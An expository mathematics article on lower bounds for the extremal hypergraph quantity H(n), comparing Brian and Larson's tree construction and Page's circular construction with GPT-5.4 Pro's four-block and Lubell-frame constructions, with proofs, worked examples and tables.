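The bound cannot be reached exactly for any n above 2, because equality would require n/(n − 1) vertices of degree n − 1, which is not a whole number. If fractions of a vertex were allowed, the bound would be exact. The n/k vertices of degree k could be divided equally among all the sets of k edges, giving each set 1/C(n−1, k−1) of a vertex. For n = 3, each edge would have one vertex of its own, each pair of edges would share half a vertex, and all three edges would share one, for a total of 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5. Any one edge would have 1 + ½ + ½ + 1 = 3 vertices, and choosing two or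 three edges would also give a count of exactly 3.

Multiplying everything by a common factor removes the fractions but also raises the counts. Doubling the pattern for n = 3 gives 11 vertices and a count of 6 for every choice, so the resulting bound is only H(6) ≥ 11, while H(6) is 14. The doubled hypergraph still has three edges, and a good witness for n = 6 needs more.

The loss gets worse for larger patterns. With ten edges, the smallest multiple that works gives a count of 2,520 for every choice and a total of 7,381 vertices. Brian and Larson's upper bound for n = 2,520 is about 21,190, and even their old lower bound is above 12,900. The fractional pattern has the right proportions, but a witness close to the upper bound needs far more edges than this scaling provides. In the transcript Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro's construction applies the same reciprocal weights to blocks of edges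 instead of single edges.

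## What lower bounds were known before 2026?

Before 2026, mathematicians had two general ways to build large witnesses. Brian and Larson's construction gives the sequence k_n, the bound that Epoch AI asked AI systems to beat. Jacob Page later found a construction that gives a larger lower bound for most n. Both bounds grow like ½ n log₂ n, which is about 72 percent of n ln n, the leading term of the upper bound.

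### Joining two smaller witnesses

To build a witness for *n*, let *a* be *n*/2 rounded down and *b* be *n*/2 rounded up. Take a witness for *a* and a witness for *b* with no vertices in common. Then add *a* new vertices to the vertex set, and put all the new vertices in every edge of both witnesses.

No vertex is isolated, so we only need to check how many vertices lie in exactly one chosen edge. A single edge contains at most b vertices of its old witness and the a new vertices, so its count is at most n. If we choose two or more edges, every new vertex lies in all of them and doesn't count. The old vertices contribute at most a from one witness and at most b from the other, so the count is again at most n.

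The number of vertices in the new hypergraph is the total for the two old ones plus a. The construction starts from a single vertex in a single edge for n = 1, so its witnesses have exactly k_n vertices, and therefore H(n) ≥ k_n.

| n | a and b | a + k_a + k_b | k_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 + 1 + 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | 2 + 3 + 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 2, 3 | 2 + 3 + 5 | 10 |
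| 6 | 3, 3 | 3 + 5 + 5 | 13 |
| 7 | 3, 4 | 3 + 5 + 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 4, 4 | 4 + 8 + 8 | 20 |
| 15 | 7, 8 | 7 + 16 + 20 | 43 |

For example, removing vertices 4 and 5 from the edges of the eight-vertex witness for n = 4 leaves {1,3}, {2,3}, {6,7} and {6,8}. These form two copies of the three-vertex witness for n = 2, and the construction adds 4 and 5 to all four edges.

Brian and Larson describe these hypergraphs as trees. The *a* new vertices form a trunk, which splits into two branches, and each branch is a smaller tree of the same kind. The tree for *n* has *n* tips, and each edge of the hypergraph is the path from the root to one tip. The degree of a vertex is the number of tips above it.

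They designed the trees for the problem with signs, where the aim is to choose rows so that many columns contain only one sign. Each trunk vertex has a + in every row that goes through one branch and a − in every row that goes through the other. Each path gives two rows, which differ only in the sign at the tip. If the chosen rows use both branches, every trunk column has both signs and doesn't count, which leaves at most a + b columns that count. If the rows use only one branch, the whole trunk counts, but the branch adds at most b columns. Either way the total is at most n, so I(n + 1) ≥ k_n + 1.

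The bound H(n) ≥ k_n was a corollary, and the trees suit the hypergraph problem less well than the problem with signs. Two edges from the same branch agree in sign on the trunk, so the trunk counts when there are signs, but without them it is not counted and the count is at most b, about half of what the problem allows. When n is a power of 2, the average count over all pairs of edges is 2(n + 1)/3, so a typical pair is about a third below the limit.

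### How fast k_n grows

The value of k_n is n + s(n), where s(n) is the total number of 1s in the binary forms of the numbers from 0 to n − 1. For n = 4, the numbers are 0, 1, 10 and 11, which contain four 1s, so k_4 = 4 + 4 = 8. For n = 15, the total is 28, so k_15 = 15 + 28 = 43.

The proof splits the n numbers into a odd numbers, which end in 1, and b even numbers. Deleting the last digit of each odd number leaves the numbers from 0 to a − 1, and doing the same to the even numbers leaves 0 to b − 1, so s(n) = a + s(a) + s(b). Adding n to the left side and a + b to the right shows that n + s(n) satisfies the same recursion as k_n. Both sequences start at 1, so they are equal.

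If n is a power of 2, the numbers below n have log₂ n binary digits each, counting leading zeros, and exactly half of all these digits are 1s. Hence

k_n = n + ½ n log₂ n.

This gives 20 for n = 8 and 48 for n = 16, but the formula is only approximate when n is not a power of 2. *Total number of 1's in binary expansions of 0, ..., n*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), credits Bellman and Shapiro with the proof that the total is ½ n log₂ n + O(n). The O(n) term is n times a function that has the same value at n and 2n. As a result, the difference k_n − ½ n log₂ n equals n at every power of 2, but is only about 0.80n at n = 21.

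Brian and Larson proved the weaker inequality k_n > ½ n log₂ n − ½ n + ½ directly from the recursion. It has the correct leading term, but at n = 16 it guarantees only 25 vertices, while the tree has 48.

### The conjecture

The two bounds put the constant multiplying n ln n in H(n) between 0.72 and 1. Brian and Larson had already conjectured in their 2019 preprint that this constant is 1. The corresponding constant for I(n) could be smaller.

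Comparing the trees' degrees with the ideal in the upper-bound proof, which has n/k vertices of degree k, shows where the trees have fewer vertices. When n is a power of 2, the tree has n vertices of degree 1 and n/2 vertices of each of the degrees 2, 4, 8 and so on up to n.

| Degrees | Ideal number of vertices | Number in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | n |
| 2 | 0.5n | 0.5n |
| 3 to 4 | 0.583n | 0.5n |
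| 5 to 8 | 0.635n | 0.5n |
| 9 to 16 | 0.663n | 0.5n |

Further down the table, the ideal number approaches n ln 2, or about 0.693n, while the tree still has 0.5n. The ratio is again 0.72. A proof of the conjecture would need a construction with close to 0.693n vertices in almost all of these ranges.

The shortfall grows slowly with n. For n = 1,024, the tree has 6,144 vertices and the upper bound is 7,689, about 25 percent more. As n increases, that percentage rises toward a limit of just under 39 percent.

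### The first seven values

For small n, the two bounds are close enough to determine H(n) or leave only a few possibilities.

| n | k_n | Upper bound | H(n) | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The bounds match |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | The bounds match |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | The bounds match |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | The bounds match |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 10 | A separate proof that 11 is impossible |
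| 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 | Two witnesses with 14 vertices |
| 7 | 16 | 18 | 17 | A computer search |

The general bounds don't match at n = 5, because the upper bound still allows 11 vertices. Epoch AI's problem write-up incorrectly says that they match there too.

Brian and Larson ruled out 11 by contradiction. They assumed that an economical hypergraph has 11 vertices and that every count is at most 5. Such a hypergraph has at most five edges, each with at most five vertices. The case where no edge has more than three vertices is the simple one described earlier.

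Now suppose that the largest edge, E, has four vertices. No other edge can have three vertices outside E, because it would share at most one vertex with E, and choosing the two together would give a count of at least 3 + 3 = 6. So each of the other edges, of which there are at most four, contains at most two of the seven vertices outside E. The four edges can therefore include those vertices at most eight times in total, so at most one of the seven lies in more than one of these edges. Choosing all the edges except E then gives a count of at least 6.

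The last case is an edge E with five vertices. By a similar argument, no other edge has more than two vertices outside E. Six vertices lie outside E, and at most four edges cover them, so some edge A contains two of them. At most three edges cover the remaining four, so another edge B contains two of those. A and B therefore each have two vertices outside E, and these pairs do not overlap.

Choosing A, B and E counts these four vertices and every vertex of E that is in neither A nor B. The limit is 5, so at most one vertex of E is in neither, and A and B together contain at least four vertices of E. But A and B have only five vertices each, so each can contain at most three vertices of E. At least two vertices of E therefore lie in exactly one of A and B. Choosing only A and B then counts at least 4 + 2 = 6 vertices, which contradicts the limit of 5.

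For n = 7, Ostrea's program, which she wrote in Java for her honours project, had to find a witness with 17 vertices and rule out one with 18. Finding the witness took a great deal of computation, but it can be checked by hand, according to Epoch AI's write-up.

The next value was still open. With k_8 = 20 and an upper bound of 21, H(8) had to be one or the other.

### Page's construction

The trees work best when n is a power of 2, because every split is then even. In *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem*, Page (2021) took this as a sign that better witnesses might exist for other n. His master's thesis describes these witnesses as partially ordered sets, but one can also describe their edges directly.

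Suppose first that n is even. Take n edges, group them into n/2 pairs and place the pairs around a circle. Then add the vertices in layers:

- Each edge gets one vertex of its own.
- Each pair gets one vertex that lies in both of its edges.
- Each run of two neighbouring pairs gets one vertex that lies in all four edges.
- Each run of four consecutive pairs gets one vertex that lies in all eight edges, and so on, with the length of the runs doubling each time.
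- Finally, every edge gets the same m extra vertices.

A run can start at any of the n/2 pairs, so each layer of runs has n/2 vertices, including the layer for single pairs.

Each n from 4 upwards can be written in exactly one way as n = 2^r + m with m between 2 and 2^r + 1, and r is the number of layers in the construction. The layers consist of runs of lengths 1, 2, 4, ..., 2^(r−1), with one length per layer. An edge lies in one run of length 1, two of length 2, four of length 4 and so on, so it gets 2^r − 1 vertices from the runs. Its own vertex and the m extra ones bring its size to n.

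If n is odd, one of the groups has three edges instead of two. The total number of vertices is

n + r⌊n/2⌋ + m.

For n = 6, r and m are both 2. If the pairs are A and B, C and D, and E and F, the 14 vertices are:

| Edges that contain the vertex | Number of vertices |
|---|---|
| One edge | 6, one for each edge |
| A, B or C, D or E, F | 3, one for each pair |
| A, B, C, D or C, D, E, F or E, F, A, B | 3, one for each run of two pairs |
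| All six edges | 2 |

Choosing A and C gives a count of 6: their own two vertices, the two vertices for their pairs, and two of the three vertices for runs of two pairs. The third, which lies in A, B, C and D, is not counted because it is in both chosen edges. The tree for n = 6 has only 13 vertices.

The trees also have n/2 vertices in every layer when n is a power of 2. A tree divides the edges into separate groups and gives each group several identical vertices, while Page's runs overlap and have one vertex each. Page's construction works equally well for other even n because the circle doesn't have to split evenly.

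### Why the counts stay low

Page's proof adds the layers one at a time and shows that for every vertex that counts in a lower layer, at least one edge's own vertex does not count. A shorter, slightly different argument adds up distances around the circle.

A single edge has a count of n, its size. With two or more edges, the m extra vertices never count. If all the chosen edges come from one group, only their own vertices count, and there are at most three.

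In the remaining case, at least two pairs are occupied, meaning that they contain chosen edges. For each occupied pair, let S be the number of steps around the circle from the previous occupied pair to the next one. The sum of S over all occupied pairs counts every step twice, so it equals twice the total number of pairs, which is n when n is even. So it is enough to show that each occupied pair contributes at most S to the count.

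If we chose both edges of the pair, the pair contributes only the edges' own two vertices, and S is at least 2. If we chose only one edge, the pair contributes that edge's own vertex and one vertex for every run that includes this pair and no other occupied pair. Each such run lies within the S − 1 pairs between the previous occupied pair and the next.

Let 2^t be the largest power of 2 below S. No run longer than 2^t fits. A given pair lies in only one run of length 1, two of length 2 and so on, so the runs shorter than 2^t contribute at most 1 + 2 + ... + 2^(t−1) = 2^t − 1. A run of length 2^t can fit in at most S − 2^t positions. The runs therefore contribute at most S − 1 in total, and the edge's own vertex brings this to S. (If the construction has no runs as long as 2^t, the contribution can only be smaller.)

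For odd n, the distances add up to n − 1. The group with three edges can exceed its S by at most one, when we choose all three, so the total is still at most n.

### What the new construction gained

At n = 20, Page's construction has 64 vertices and the tree has 60. Page's construction therefore solves the warm-up that Epoch AI later set. At n = 7, both have 16 vertices, so neither produces the 17-vertex witness that Ostrea found.

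When n is 6, 12, 24 or 48, the gain over k_n is n/6 vertices (1, 2, 4 or 8). These values show that the gain can grow in proportion to n, although Epoch AI's write-up describes it as a term of order log n. There is no gain when n is close to a power of 2. Even a gain of n/6 is too small to improve k_n by a constant factor, because k_n grows like n log n. The leading term remains ½ n log₂ n because each layer has about n/2 vertices and the degrees double from one layer to the next, as in the trees.

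### Why mathematicians expected a better bound

Brian expected further progress on the lower bound partly because Page had shown that k_n is too low for most n.

Brian also argued in the write-up that the lower bound k_n was too low in the first two cases where the bounds differ, which he gave as n = 6 and n = 7. In fact the bounds first differ at n = 5, where k_n equals the true value, so this evidence is a little weaker than it looks.

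Epoch AI's problem page described the known lower bounds as probably "suboptimal, even asymptotically", meaning that even their leading term was too small. According to an archived copy of the page, Brian put the chance that the problem was solvable as stated at 95 to 99 percent. But mathematicians who had worked on H(n) seemed to agree that improving either bound would take "some kind of conceptual breakthrough".

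Faster computers were unlikely to help, because Brian estimated that even a fairly selective search for n = 15 and 45 vertices would have about 10¹⁶³ candidates. He considered only edges with 14 or 15 vertices, since nearly every edge in the known small witnesses has n or n − 1 vertices, but that still leaves about 512 billion possible edges.

Brian saw no real reason for larger witnesses to follow the same pattern. Allowing edges with 8 to 15 vertices raises the number of possible edges to about 628 billion and the number of candidates to about 7.1 × 10¹⁶⁴. Checking each candidate would also take many thousands of operations, but the estimate of 10¹³⁸ years counts each check as one operation. He concluded that brute force probably could not improve the bound for any n ≥ 10.

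## How did GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer beat the old bound?

Brian and Larson build their trees by joining two witnesses at a time. GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer, in the transcript that Epoch AI published, joins four at once. Starting from the same four witnesses, the new step can add about 13 vertices for every 12 that two rounds of the old step would add. This gain recurs at every size, so it improves k_n by a constant factor. The answer proves H(n) ≥ (57/56)·k_n for every n ≥ 15.

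A block is a smaller witness used as a component of a larger one. Its capacity is the largest exactly-once count allowed inside it, so a witness for n = 3 can serve as a block of capacity 3. To join blocks, we add new vertices and put each one in every edge of certain blocks, which are called its support. In a tree, we join only two blocks at each step, and every added vertex has both as its support. Four blocks allow eleven supports: six pairs, four triples and the full set. We then have to decide how many vertices to add for each support.

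### Frames

A frame is a small hypergraph that serves as a pattern for adding these vertices. It has one edge for each block. The edge for a block of capacity c has exactly c vertices of its own, and every other vertex is shared and lies in the edges of all the blocks in its support. The pattern is a frame if, for any choice of its edges, the exactly-once count is at most the sum of all the capacities.

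The chosen edges always contribute all of their own vertices to the count, so the condition limits the shared vertices. For any choice of edges, the number of shared vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge must be at most the total capacity of the blocks we left out.

The old step is the two-block case of the frame. Let the capacities be *a* and *b*, with *a* no larger than *b*, and let the two edges share *a* vertices. The count is 2*a* for the first edge alone, and *a* + *b* for the second edge alone or for both together. If *a* is *n*/2 rounded down and *b* is *n*/2 rounded up, the shared vertices are the *a* trunk vertices of Brian and Larson's tree.

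No improvement is possible with two blocks, because one more shared vertex would give the second edge a + b + 1 vertices, which is over the limit.

### Substituting witnesses into a frame

The frame alone is usually a poor witness because most of its vertices belong to only one edge. The next step replaces those vertices with something larger, and GPT-5.4 Pro's substitution lemma gives the conditions under which this is safe.

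The construction combines a frame with capacities n_1, ..., n_t and t hypergraphs, where the i-th hypergraph has no partition larger than n_i. The whole i-th hypergraph replaces the private vertices of the i-th frame edge and becomes the i-th block. Each shared vertex is then added to all the edges of every block in its support. The resulting hypergraph has no partition larger than n_1 + ... + n_t.

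For example, the frame with capacities 2 and 2 has six vertices, two private to each edge and two shared. If we replace each private pair with the three-vertex witness for n = 2, we get the eight-vertex witness for n = 4.

To prove the lemma, let P be any set of edges in the new hypergraph. Each block falls into one of three cases.

- If P contains no edge of the block, none of the block's own vertices count.
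- If P contains one edge of the block, at most n_i of the block's own vertices count, because the block has no partition larger than n_i.
- If P contains two or more edges of the block, the same limit of n_i applies. In addition, no added vertex with this block in its support can count, because it lies in all the block's edges and therefore in at least two chosen ones.

An added vertex can therefore count only if exactly one block in its support has a chosen edge and P contains only one edge of that block.

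For every block with at least one edge in P, we choose the corresponding frame edge. In the frame, the chosen edges contribute their full capacities, which is at least as much as the blocks contribute to u(P). Every added vertex that counts for P also counts in the frame, since its support includes exactly one of these blocks. This proves the lemma, because u(P) is at most the count in the frame, and the frame condition limits that count to n_1 + ... + n_t.

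GPT-5.4 Pro's own proof is slightly longer. Its definition of a frame also requires the corresponding inequality for every smaller collection of blocks, after discarding the shared vertices whose supports reach outside that collection. The proof then sets aside the blocks with two or more chosen edges and applies that inequality to the rest. The extra requirement already follows from the main one. Given any choice of edges within the smaller collection, we can add the frame edges of every block outside it. The shared vertices that counted before still count, and each of those outside blocks adds exactly its capacity to both sides of the inequality.

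The lemma makes checking much easier because a frame with four blocks has only 15 non-empty sets of edges, however many edges the blocks contain.

### The frame with 13 shared vertices

The answer's central frame has four blocks of capacity 3, so no count may exceed 12. It has 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 shared vertices, with one for each pair of blocks, one for each triple and three for all four.

All four blocks play the same role, so only the number of chosen edges matters.

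| Frame edges chosen | Private vertices | Vertices shared by a pair | By a triple | By all four | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

For instance, if we choose the edges for blocks 1 and 2, the pairs that count are {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4}. The other two pairs don't count, because {1,2} lies in both chosen edges and {3,4} lies in neither. The triples that count are {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}, because the other two contain both 1 and 2.

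Two rounds of the old step on the same blocks add only 12 vertices. The first round joins blocks 1 and 2 with three new vertices and blocks 3 and 4 with another three. This leaves two blocks of capacity 6, and the second round joins them with six vertices that belong to every edge. As a four-block frame, this pattern also reaches a count of 12 for almost every choice of blocks. The exceptions are the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 3 and 4, for which only the six private vertices are counted.

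The new frame removes this waste. It still has six vertices shared by pairs of edges, but with one for each pair instead of three for {1,2} and three for {3,4}. It also replaces the six vertices in all four edges with three such vertices and four shared by triples of edges, for a net gain of one vertex.

No frame with these capacities can add 14. The upper-bound argument in which edges are chosen in a random order also applies to frames, because a frame is a hypergraph. With four edges and no count above 12, a frame has at most 12 + 12/2 + 12/3 + 12/4 = 25 vertices. Twelve of these are private, which leaves 13. In the old pattern, the two low counts lower the average over pairs from 12 to 10, so the second term is 5 instead of 6 and the total is 24.

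On the problem page, Epoch AI published Brian's comment that the whole solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction" and to some extent mirrors the intricacy of the upper bound. The frame already connects directly to the upper-bound proof. The ideal but fractional hypergraph that meets the upper bound for four edges has one private vertex for each edge, a third of a vertex for each pair and each triple of edges, and one vertex for the full set. Multiplying everything by 3 gives the 13-vertex frame.

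For n = 12, the bare frame gives a witness with 25 vertices, while the tree gives one with 32. Replacing each edge's three private vertices with the five-vertex witness for n = 3 raises the frame's total to 4·5 + 13 = 33, one more than the tree's.

The triples also give vertices degrees that don't occur in the trees when n is a power of 2. Every block in GPT-5.4 Pro's construction has as many edges as its capacity, so with four equal blocks, a vertex shared by a triple lies in three quarters of all the edges.

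### When n is not a multiple of 12

Two frames on the same blocks can be combined by keeping the shared vertices of both and adding the private ones together. The result is also a frame, because the capacities and the counts for every choice of edges add up. Combining q copies of the 13-vertex frame therefore gives each block a capacity of 3q, with 13q shared vertices, which covers n = 12q.

For other values of n, write n = 12q + t, where t is the remainder after dividing by 12. GPT-5.4 Pro splits n into four parts that are as equal as possible. The q copies of the main frame use 3q of each part, and a small extra frame, called a residual gadget, handles the leftover capacities, which add up to t. The answer lists one residual gadget for each remainder.

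| Remainder t | Leftover capacities of blocks 1 to 4 | Supports of the extra vertices | Extra vertices | Extra vertices from two binary rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | {3,4} | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | {2,3,4} twice | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Each triple once | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | {1,2,3}; all four blocks three times | 4 | 4 |
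| 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}; all four twice | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4}, {1,2,3}; all four twice | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Each triple twice | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3}; each triple once; all four twice | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Those for t = 4 and t = 6 together | 10 | 9 |
| 11 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | Those for t = 4 and t = 7 together | 10 | 10 |

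The gadgets for t = 6, 9 and 10 each have one more vertex than the old step would give. The other gadgets only match the old step, so for those remainders the whole gain comes from the copies of the main frame.

The gadget for t = 6 is useful on its own. Its capacities are 1, 1, 2 and 2, so no count may exceed 6. The edge for block 1 has one private vertex and five shared ones, and the edge for block 3 has two private vertices and four shared ones, so each gives a count of 6. Choosing blocks 1 and 3 together gives three private vertices and three shared ones, with supports {1,2}, {3,4} and {1,2,4}, again a count of 6. No other choice of blocks gives a count above 6.

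Substituting two single vertices and two copies of the three-vertex witness gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 14 vertices, the exact value of H(6). Epoch AI's write-up of the problem describes Brian and Larson's two 14-vertex examples as "rather difficult to find".

### The recurrence and the case n = 15

The number of vertices in the construction is A_n, which starts with A_1 = 1. For larger n there are two options, and A_n is whichever total is greater:

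- The binary step splits n into a and b, as in the trees, and gives a + A_a + A_b vertices.
- The four-block step, available from n = 4, splits n into four nearly equal parts and adds the shared vertices of the main frame and the residual gadget to the four smaller witnesses.

The binary option is worth keeping because it sometimes gives more vertices. At n = 12, the four-block step gives 33 vertices, but joining two of the new 14-vertex witnesses for n = 6 in the old way gives 6 + 14 + 14 = 34.

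To compare the four-block step with the trees for every n, we write n = 4m + r, where r is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Then r of the blocks have capacity m + 1 and the others have capacity m. The symbol ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number.

| r | Shared vertices in the four-block step | Vertices added by two binary rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4m + ⌊m/3⌋ | 4m |
| 1 | 4m + ⌊(m + 1)/3⌋ | 4m |
| 2 | 4m + 1 + ⌊(m + 2)/3⌋ | 4m + 1 |
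| 3 | 4m + 2 + ⌊m/3⌋ | 4m + 2 |

The advantage is about m/3, or n/12, each time we apply the step.

For n = 15, m and r are both 3, so the blocks have capacities 3, 4, 4 and 4. The smaller witnesses are the familiar ones with five vertices for n = 3 and eight for n = 4, which together have 5 + 3·8 = 29 vertices. The main frame adds 13, and the gadget for t = 3 adds two more, shared by the three blocks of capacity 4. The total is

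5 + 3·8 + 15 = 44.

The tree has k_15 = 43 vertices, since two binary rounds add only 14 to the same four blocks. Page's construction also has 43, so 44 is more than either of mathematicians' earlier general constructions had.

This hypergraph has 15 edges, so it has 32,768 sets of edges. The substitution lemma reduces the check to the 15 non-empty choices in the frame, which fall into seven types.

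| Blocks in use | Number of such choices | Private vertices | Shared vertices that count | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block of capacity 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| One block of capacity 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| The block of capacity 3 and one of capacity 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Two blocks of capacity 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| The block of capacity 3 and two of capacity 4 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| All three blocks of capacity 4 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
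| All four blocks | 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

No count is above 15, so H(15) ≥ 44.

The Python function in the answer follows the recurrence. It first computes A_1, A_2, ..., A_n and records which option gave each value, then builds the witness for n from smaller witnesses. It stores each vertex as a list of the edges that contain it, which makes the joining step simple because a shared vertex gets all the edges of the blocks in its support. Finally, the function converts these lists into a list of vertices for each edge and prints the result. The witness always has exactly n edges, and the running time is proportional to the length of the output, so the function easily met the ten-minute limit for n up to 100.

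### A constant factor for every n from 15

GPT-5.4 Pro proved the constant-factor improvement by induction, with the constant c = 57/56.

The first part is a direct calculation of A_n and k_n for n from 15 to 59. The ratio A_n/k_n is smallest at n = 32, where it is 114/112, or 57/56. The gain is small there because each of the four blocks has capacity 8, and A_8 and k_8 are both 20. The blocks therefore add no gain, and the four-block step gains only two vertices.

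For n ≥ 60, each of the four blocks has capacity at least 15, so we can assume the inequality already holds for all of them. Together, the smaller witnesses then have at least c times as many vertices as the corresponding trees.

It remains to compare the added vertices. Two binary rounds add at most 4m + 2. To be c times as large, the number of vertices in the four-block step must exceed the binary number by at least one part in 56, and (4m + 2)/56 is always enough. The actual excess is at least ⌊m/3⌋. At m = 15 this is 5, while the requirement is about 1.1, and the margin grows with m. Adding the two comparisons gives A_n ≥ c·k_n, and since H(n) ≥ A_n,

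H(n) ≥ (57/56)·k_n for every n ≥ 15.

This completed the task that Epoch AI had set. No larger constant works for A_n over the whole range, because it would fail at n = 32. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote that the improvement "already starts" at 15, but the same inequality holds from n = 9 onwards and fails at smaller values such as 8. A later repository, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, includes a proof of the substitution lemma in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It also uses an improved construction to raise the constant to 26/25 for every n ≥ 15.

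### The long-run ratio

The constant 57/56 is a gain of less than 2 percent, but that is for the worst case in the range. The construction does better for large n, as GPT-5.4 Pro worked out in its second answer.

Suppose we apply the four-block step repeatedly, first to n, then to each of the four parts, and so on. The first step adds about 13n/12 shared vertices. The four parts again have total size n, so the steps at the next level also add about 13n/12 between them. The parts shrink by a factor of four each time, so there are about log₄ n levels, which is half of log₂ n. The total is therefore about

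(13/24)·n log₂ n.

Two binary rounds also divide the size by four, but they add only about n vertices, which gives the old total of about (12/24)·n log₂ n. So the ratio of A_n to k_n tends to 13/12, a gain of about 8.3 percent. Mixing in binary rounds can't raise this limit, because they add fewer vertices for the same reduction in size.

Rounding doesn't affect the limit either. Each four-block step adds at least 13/12 of the size it splits, minus two vertices. There are fewer than n/3 steps, so rounding loses O(n) vertices in total, which is negligible next to n log n.

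GPT-5.4 Pro found the coefficient with a short calculation. If A_n is close to c·n log₂ n for some constant c, then the total for four parts of size n/4 is smaller by 2cn, because log₂(n/4) = log₂ n − 2. The 13n/12 shared vertices must make up this difference, so 2c = 13/12 and c = 13/24.

The ratio approaches its limit slowly. If n = 4^s and we use only the four-block step, the number of vertices is exactly

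(13s/12 + 8/9)·4^s + 1/9,

while the tree has (s + 1)·4^s. For s = 2 the two numbers are 49 and 48. At n = 1,024 they are 6,457 and 6,144, a difference of about 5.1 percent, and the difference along this sequence doesn't reach 8 percent until n = 4⁵⁸, which is about 8 × 10³⁴.

The leading term of the bound on the conjecture's quantity rises from about 0.72 n ln n to about 0.78 n ln n. Four equal blocks cannot raise it further, because the random-order argument limits the shared vertices in any four-block frame to 13/12 of the total capacity. A larger constant required frames with more blocks.

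## How does the construction reach the best possible constant?

In its third answer in the transcript published by Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro generalized the construction from four blocks to any number of blocks, t. For each t, the construction gives a lower bound that grows like a constant times n ln n, and this constant approaches 1 as t increases. The upper bound that Brian and Larson proved also has the leading term n ln n, so the two bounds together prove Brian and Larson's conjecture.

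### How many vertices to add for each support

Take t blocks, all of capacity c. A support can be any set of two or more blocks. For every support of size s, the construction adds

c / C(t−1, s−1)

new vertices and puts each of them in every edge of the blocks in that support. These must be whole numbers, so c has to be divisible by every entry in row t − 1 of Pascal's triangle.

The formula has this form because of how many vertices a single edge can contain. The edge's block belongs to C(t−1, s−1) supports of size s, because the other s − 1 blocks come from the remaining t − 1. Multiplying this count by the number of vertices added for each support gives c for every s. The edge therefore contains c added vertices for each of the t − 1 support sizes and at most c vertices of its own block. The sum is at most tc, which is the total capacity of the blocks and the limit for the new hypergraph.

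The smallest cases match earlier constructions. With t = 2, the construction adds c vertices shared by both blocks, which is the old tree step for even n. With t = 4 and c = 3, it is the frame with 13 shared vertices from the first answer. With t = 3 and c = 2, it adds one vertex for each pair of blocks and two for all three. If each block is the three-vertex witness for n = 2, the result has 9 + 5 = 14 vertices, the exact value of H(6), and is the same hypergraph as Page's witness for n = 6.

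For t = 5, the row of Pascal's triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so the smallest possible capacity is 12. The construction adds three vertices for each pair of blocks, two for each triple, three for each set of four and 12 for all five, which makes 30 + 20 + 15 + 12 = 77 vertices in total. No count may exceed 60. If we choose one edge in each of several blocks and each of these blocks contributes its full capacity, the counts are as follows.

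| Blocks in use | Blocks' own vertices | Shared by a pair | By a triple | By four blocks | By all five | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

For instance, when two blocks are in use, a triple counts if it contains one of those two and two of the other three. There are 2 × 3 = 6 such triples, with two vertices each, which gives the 12 in the table. If every block is a 34-vertex witness for n = 12, the whole hypergraph has 5 × 34 + 77 = 247 vertices for n = 60, while the tree has 232.

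The repository *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* calls this pattern a Lubell frame. The name presumably refers to David Lubell, who in 1966 used reciprocals of binomial coefficients in a short proof of Sperner's theorem about families of sets.

### Why no count exceeds the limit

The substitution lemma means we only need to check the frame, which has one edge for each block. If we choose i of its t edges, where i is at least 1, we leave out m = t − i edges. The blocks left out have a total capacity of cm, so we need to show that at most cm added vertices count.

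An added vertex counts if its support contains exactly one of the i chosen blocks. If the support also contains j of the m other blocks, there are i × C(m, j) possible supports, each of size j + 1 and each with c/C(t−1, j) vertices. The number of added vertices that count is therefore

i × c × [C(m,1)/C(t−1,1) + C(m,2)/C(t−1,2) + ... + C(m,m)/C(t−1,m)].

The sum in brackets has a simple value because of the identity

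C(m,0)/C(N,0) + C(m,1)/C(N,1) + ... + C(m,m)/C(N,m) = (N + 1)/(N − m + 1),

which holds whenever m is at most N.

GPT-5.4 Pro used this identity without proving it, but a shuffled pack of cards gives a quick proof. Suppose the pack has N cards, m red and the rest black. The fraction C(m, j)/C(N, j) is the probability that the top j cards are all red. Adding these probabilities for j = 1, 2, ..., m gives the average number of red cards above the first black card. The N − m black cards divide the red cards into N − m + 1 groups, some of which may be empty. All the groups have the same average size, so the average for the top group is m/(N − m + 1). The j = 0 term adds 1, so the total is (N + 1)/(N − m + 1).

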